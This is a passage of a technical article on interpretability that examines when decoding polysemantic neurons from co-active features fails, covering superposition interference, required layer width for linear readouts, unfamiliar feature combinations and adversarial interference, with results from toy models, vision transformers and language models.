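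A supervised probe can reveal what a latent misses. For the wheels latent, an analyst would label some of the neuron's activating images by hand, fit a wheels probe to the layer's activations, and collect new images on which the probe detects wheels but the latent is inactive. If the same few latents are active on these images, and their directions overlap with the probe's, they have probably absorbed the wheels feature. Adding them to the rule should recover many of the missed cases. The labelled images should include cats beside wheels and car fronts with no wheels in view, because strongly correlated concepts are also hard to separate with probes.

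The opposite mismatch, where the latent is active on an image without wheels, suggests hedging or blending. A histogram of the latent's activations can help distinguish the two. Hedging typically produces weak false activations, while a blended latent can activate strongly for each of its meanings.

When intervening on a latent, an analyst should keep the change within the range that occurs on real inputs and also measure its effect on unrelated concepts. Changing unrelated latents by a similar amount gives a baseline. Absorption can make the intervention produce a false negative. On an image with alloy wheels, the wheels latent is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing, even if later layers use the wheel information still in the layer. Removing the probe's direction from the layer would better test whether they use it.

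## When does the decoding break down?

The decoding can misread a neuron even when it uses the right features. This can happen when several competing features are active at once, the disambiguating feature is hard to read, the layer is too narrow, or new inputs combine features in unfamiliar ways.

### Several competitors at once

The calculations with context features assumed that exactly one competing feature was active. Suppose instead that ten features share a neuron and each occurs independently with probability p. When one of them is active, at least one of the other nine is active too with probability

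1 − (1 − p)⁹.

The chance that an active feature shares the neuron with another active feature is 8.6 per cent if p is 1 per cent, and 61 per cent if p is 10 per cent. The figures are lower if we count inputs instead of features. Of the inputs that activate the neuron, 4.5 per cent activate more than one of its features if p is 1 per cent, and 41 per cent do if p is 10 per cent. By the same reasoning, an active feature in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's 50-neuron network shared a given neuron with another active feature about 18 per cent of the time.

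Real features are seldom independent, so an analyst with labelled inputs should count the overlaps directly.

Decoding a neuron with many competing features also takes more than one disambiguating feature. If we know only that the neuron is active, our uncertainty about which of the ten features are present is about 3.7 bits when p is 1 per cent and 5.8 bits when p is 10 per cent. A disambiguating feature that is either on or off provides at most one bit, so settling every case would take at least four of them when p is 1 per cent and at least six when p is 10 per cent.

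An unusually large activation can show that two competing features are both present, which a context feature alone can't. If each feature contributes at most 1, an activation of 1.4 must come from at least two features. An activation of 1 or less could come from one feature or several.

Some combinations of features can't be decoded by any readout. In a toy code, for example, two features can together produce (1, 1), which is also the code for a third. Shi and colleagues find another example in the triangle described earlier, where three features share two dimensions with 120° between their directions. When all three are active at equal strength, their directions cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as for an empty input. No cue computed from that layer could separate these two inputs, because it would have the same value on both.

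### Errors in the cue

The disambiguating feature usually shares its layer with many other features, so its readout also contains interference. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) analyses how large this interference gets when feature directions are random. In a layer of d neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d. The overlaps have random signs and partly cancel, so k active features of value 1 together shift the readout by about √(k/d).

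With 1,000 neurons and 50 active features, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.22. If we count the cue as present when its readout exceeds 0.5, interference produces a false alarm about 1.3 per cent of the time. Misses are slightly rarer because a present feature receives interference from only the other 49 active features, while an absent one receives it from all 50.

Vompa also points out that interference and other noise reduce the same margin for error. Suppose the readout also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. This noise alone would cause false alarms 0.6 per cent of the time. Combined with the interference, it would cause them 4.8 per cent of the time, much more than the sum of the rates that each would cause alone.

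The cue is then right about 95 per cent of the time. If the decoding depends on five such readings and their errors are independent, the probability that all five are correct is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. To get all five right 95 per cent of the time, each would have to be about 99 per cent accurate.

In superposition, the errors may well not be independent, because one strongly active feature can disturb several readings at once. The chance that all five readings are correct can be anywhere from 75 to 95 per cent, depending on how the errors coincide.

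Errors accumulate only if the rule needs every reading. If the five cues are alternative signs of the same competitor, the analyst can take a majority vote, which is correct 99.9 per cent of the time when the errors are independent. But if all five cues fail on the same inputs, the vote is no better than one cue, so checking for shared failures is worthwhile when choosing several cues.

### How wide must the layer be?

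Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers often treat as the same thing. A layer represents its features linearly if its activations are a sum of feature directions scaled by the features' values. The features are linearly accessible if a fixed linear readout can recover those values. Linear accessibility requires a much wider layer than linear representation alone.

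Their theorems concern a layer of d neurons that stores m features, of which at most k are active on any input. Feature values lie between −1 and 1. The designer may choose both the feature directions and the readouts, but every readout must be within ε of the correct value on every permitted input. For a fixed ε, a width proportional to k² log m is enough, and the width must grow at least as fast as

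(k²/log k) × log(m/k).

The near-quadratic growth is in k, the number of features active at once. The total number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so a layer can store exponentially more features than it has neurons, as long as few are active at once.

The required width grows with the square of k because the decoding must work for every combination of k active features. If each overlap is smaller than ε/k, then k active features together shift a readout by less than ε. Random directions have overlaps this small once the width d is around k² log m/ε². For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues show that in a narrower layer, some readout must overlap by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input that contains exactly k of these same-sign features shifts the readout by more than ε.

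Sparse optimisation needs far less width than a fixed readout. It searches for feature values that would produce the observed activations and picks the set with the smallest total absolute value. Classical results from 2006 by Candès, Tao, Donoho and others, which Garg and colleagues restate, show that this can exactly recover every combination of k active features out of m with a width proportional to k log(m/k).

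When two of the three features with directions at 120° are active with value 1, a ReLU readout returns ½ for each, but the search for the smallest set of active features that fits, with nonnegative values, correctly returns 1, 1 and 0. When all three are active with value 1, the search also fails, returning zeros. The theorem therefore requires directions for which no two sparse combinations produce the same activations. Suitable random directions almost always meet this condition, but the directions in a trained network may not.

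*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the two growth formulas for a million features with 100 active at once. The last two rows of this table use the same numbers in explicit bounds from Vompa and from Garg and colleagues, with an allowed error of 0.5, no added noise and a 1 per cent chance of failure.

| Readout | Must work on | Width | Constants included? |
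|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination | About 920 | No |
| Fixed linear readout | Every combination | About 20,000 needed | No |
| Fixed linear readout | A given combination, with random directions | About 15,300 is enough | Yes |
| Fixed linear readout | Every combination | About 2.6 million is enough | Yes |

A typical language-model layer with 4,096 dimensions lies between the first two figures, but both are rough. The lower bound for graded features ignores constants and formally applies here only if the allowed error exceeds 2.2. A readout that always returned 0 would have a smaller error. A companion theorem for features that are either on or off requires only that k be less than √m, which holds in this example.

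The third row relaxes the requirement. Vompa proves that for any one set of active features, a linear readout through random directions will probably succeed at a width proportional to k log m, without the square. Some combinations may still fail, and the guarantee doesn't identify which ones. In simulations with 2 to 24 active features and 40,000 trials per setting, a version of this calculation closely predicted the failure rate when failures were rare.

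Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout doesn't reduce the necessary growth in width, so the square is still needed. If the ReLU's output is positive exactly when a feature is present, its input must be higher with the feature than without it, so a threshold on a linear readout would work as well. A ReLU does let two features share one number as h = a − b, but this scheme fails when both features are active, and the theorems require success on every combination.

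This result also applies to the gate ReLU(n + c − 1) if c is a linear readout of the same layer. It might not apply if another nonlinear step cleaned up c first, but Garg and colleagues leave such two-layer readouts to future work.

None of these results guarantees that an analyst can decode a particular neuron. They apply to decoding from all the neurons in a layer together, with feature directions chosen or drawn at random to make decoding possible. A layer could be wide enough for every feature to be readable from all its neurons, but an analyst with only one neuron and one co-active feature as a cue might still be unable to tell two candidate features apart.

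A narrow layer does not rule out decoding either. The lower bound implies that some feature will be misread in some combination of features, but that combination may never occur on inputs that activate the neuron. An analyst also needs only a few of the million features as cues. With random directions, 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, about 0.14 per cent of readings are off by more than 0.5. That error rate would be good enough for one cue, even though about 1,400 of the million readings would be wrong on a typical input.

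### Unfamiliar combinations

A rule based on context can fail when the context changes. Suppose cars and cat faces are equally common, and wheels appear with 90 per cent of cars and 10 per cent of cat faces, as in the earlier example. The rule "wheels mean car" is then correct 90 per cent of the time. In photographs from a garage where cats sleep beside the cars, wheels might appear with 80 per cent of cat faces. The rule's accuracy would fall to 55 per cent, although the neuron and both readouts work as before.

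An analyst could notice this without labels, because the share of activating images with wheels rises from 50 to 85 per cent. But if wheels became visible in half of the car images and half of the cat images, the rule would be useless and this check would miss it, because the overall share would still be 50 per cent.

Readouts that don't rely on context can also fail on new combinations of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this by training on inputs that combined some pairs of features and holding out other pairs. For example, features 1 and 2 occurred together in training, as did 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 occurred together only in the test. A linear probe that was perfect on the training combinations could fail on the new ones, and SAEs recovered the active features poorly.

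The SAEs failed mainly because they had learned the wrong directions, not because they process each input in a single step. FISTA, a sparse-optimisation algorithm that solves each input from scratch, recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true directions, but still performed worse with the directions the SAEs had learned. An older method of learning directions did better than the SAEs on small problems but also failed when there were many features.

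This is encouraging for an analyst who knows the directions, but nobody has the true directions for a language model. On activations from Pythia-70M, sparse optimisation with learned directions was the only unsupervised method that beat a probe on the raw activations. It also outperformed a common type of SAE on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B. These were standard probing benchmarks, so they provide weaker evidence about new combinations than the synthetic test does.

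Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that co-occurring features had nearly perpendicular directions in their toy models, so a layer could seem almost free of superposition on a narrow range of inputs. They warned that explanations based on such a range were unlikely to hold across the full range of inputs, or beyond it. A decoding rule fitted only to street scenes has this weakness, since features from other kinds of scene may interfere with its cues.

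### Adversarial interference

Random interference partly cancels, but an adversary can choose changes that add up. Suppose a readout has an overlap of +0.1 or −0.1 with each of 100 other features, and each of those features changes by 0.05. If the signs of the changes are random, the readout typically shifts by about 0.05. If an adversary chooses every sign to raise the readout, it shifts by 0.5, which could be enough to switch on a false cue.

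Elhage and colleagues tested this effect in their toy models in 2022, with attacks no larger than a tenth of the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it rose and fell closely with the number of features per dimension. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80 per cent as large as the input. The researchers hesitated to apply the result to real networks because there are good explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

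Stevinson and colleagues later tested the mechanism more directly. Their synthetic networks had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, using a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The researchers could recompute the correct class after any change to the input, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one. They used the overlaps to calculate the most damaging change, then compared it with the changes that a standard attack algorithm found. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded at any attack size tested.

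Image classifiers showed a similar pattern. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output, then used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network was also much less accurate on unaltered images (59 per cent, against 89 per cent for the ten-dimensional one), but networks of another type showed the same trend in interference with a smaller loss of accuracy.

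In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay also concentrated the activations in fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Their features were the output classes, whose directions they could read from the weights, so the experiments did not test whether an attack can make co-active features a misleading cue to what a polysemantic neuron represents.

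Interference between unrelated features inside language models is closer to that case. Gong, Lai and Song (2025), in *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions*, studied it in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, using SAEs with 32,768 latents. They grouped latents by the meaning of their descriptions and selected 1,200 target latents in Pythia and 450 in GPT-2. For each target, they ranked latents from other groups by how much their directions overlapped with the target's.

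Shifting a model's activations along the direction of one of these supposedly unrelated latents made words associated with the target more likely. The effect generally grew with the overlap and was weaker in GPT-2. In another test, Gong and colleagues inserted words associated with the unrelated latents into prompts and measured how often place names were among the model's ten most likely next words.

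| Source of the added words | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 50% | 40% |
| Latents with high overlap | 31% | 19% |
| Latents with low overlap | 22% | 15% |
| Random words | 23% | 14% |

High overlap made a difference of 5 to 8 percentage points compared with random words, while low overlap made almost none. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, showed the same pattern.

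It is less clear that the latents were unrelated, because Gong and colleagues relied on descriptions written by a language model, which can miss a shared meaning. In one of their examples, a latent for surnames made "Berlin" and "London" more likely. Surnames and cities are both proper names, so the overlap might reflect a real relationship. They also scaled each shift in activations to maximise its effect, so the first result overstates what would happen on ordinary text.

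Decoding can fail when a feature unrelated to either competitor makes the cue appear present. For example, a strongly active feature with a value of 1.5 and an overlap of 0.4 with the wheels readout adds 0.6 to that readout, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5 even when no wheels are present. An analyst can look for such features by comparing their directions with the readout direction, then check whether they are ever strongly active on inputs that activate the shared neuron.

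| Failure | Observable sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Several competitors are active | Errors rise with the number of competitors present, and some activations exceed what one feature can produce | Score inputs with one, two and more competitors separately |
| Errors in the cues accumulate | The rule works with hand-labelled cues but not with cues read from the layer | Replace the readings with true labels one at a time, and check whether their errors coincide |
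| The layer is too narrow for a linear readout | Errors grow as more features of any kind become active | Compare linear readout with sparse optimisation, using the same known directions |
| The usual pairing changes | The cue's frequency shifts on inputs that activate the neuron, or its stated probabilities stop matching the outcomes | Hold out particular combinations, and label a sample from each new source |
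| An adversary exploits interference | A small change to the input flips the answer while the true features stay the same | Compare worst-case changes with random changes of the same size |
| An unrelated feature triggers the cue | The cue is active on inputs that lack its feature, and the same other feature is active each time | Vary the suspected feature within its normal range while holding the competitors fixed |
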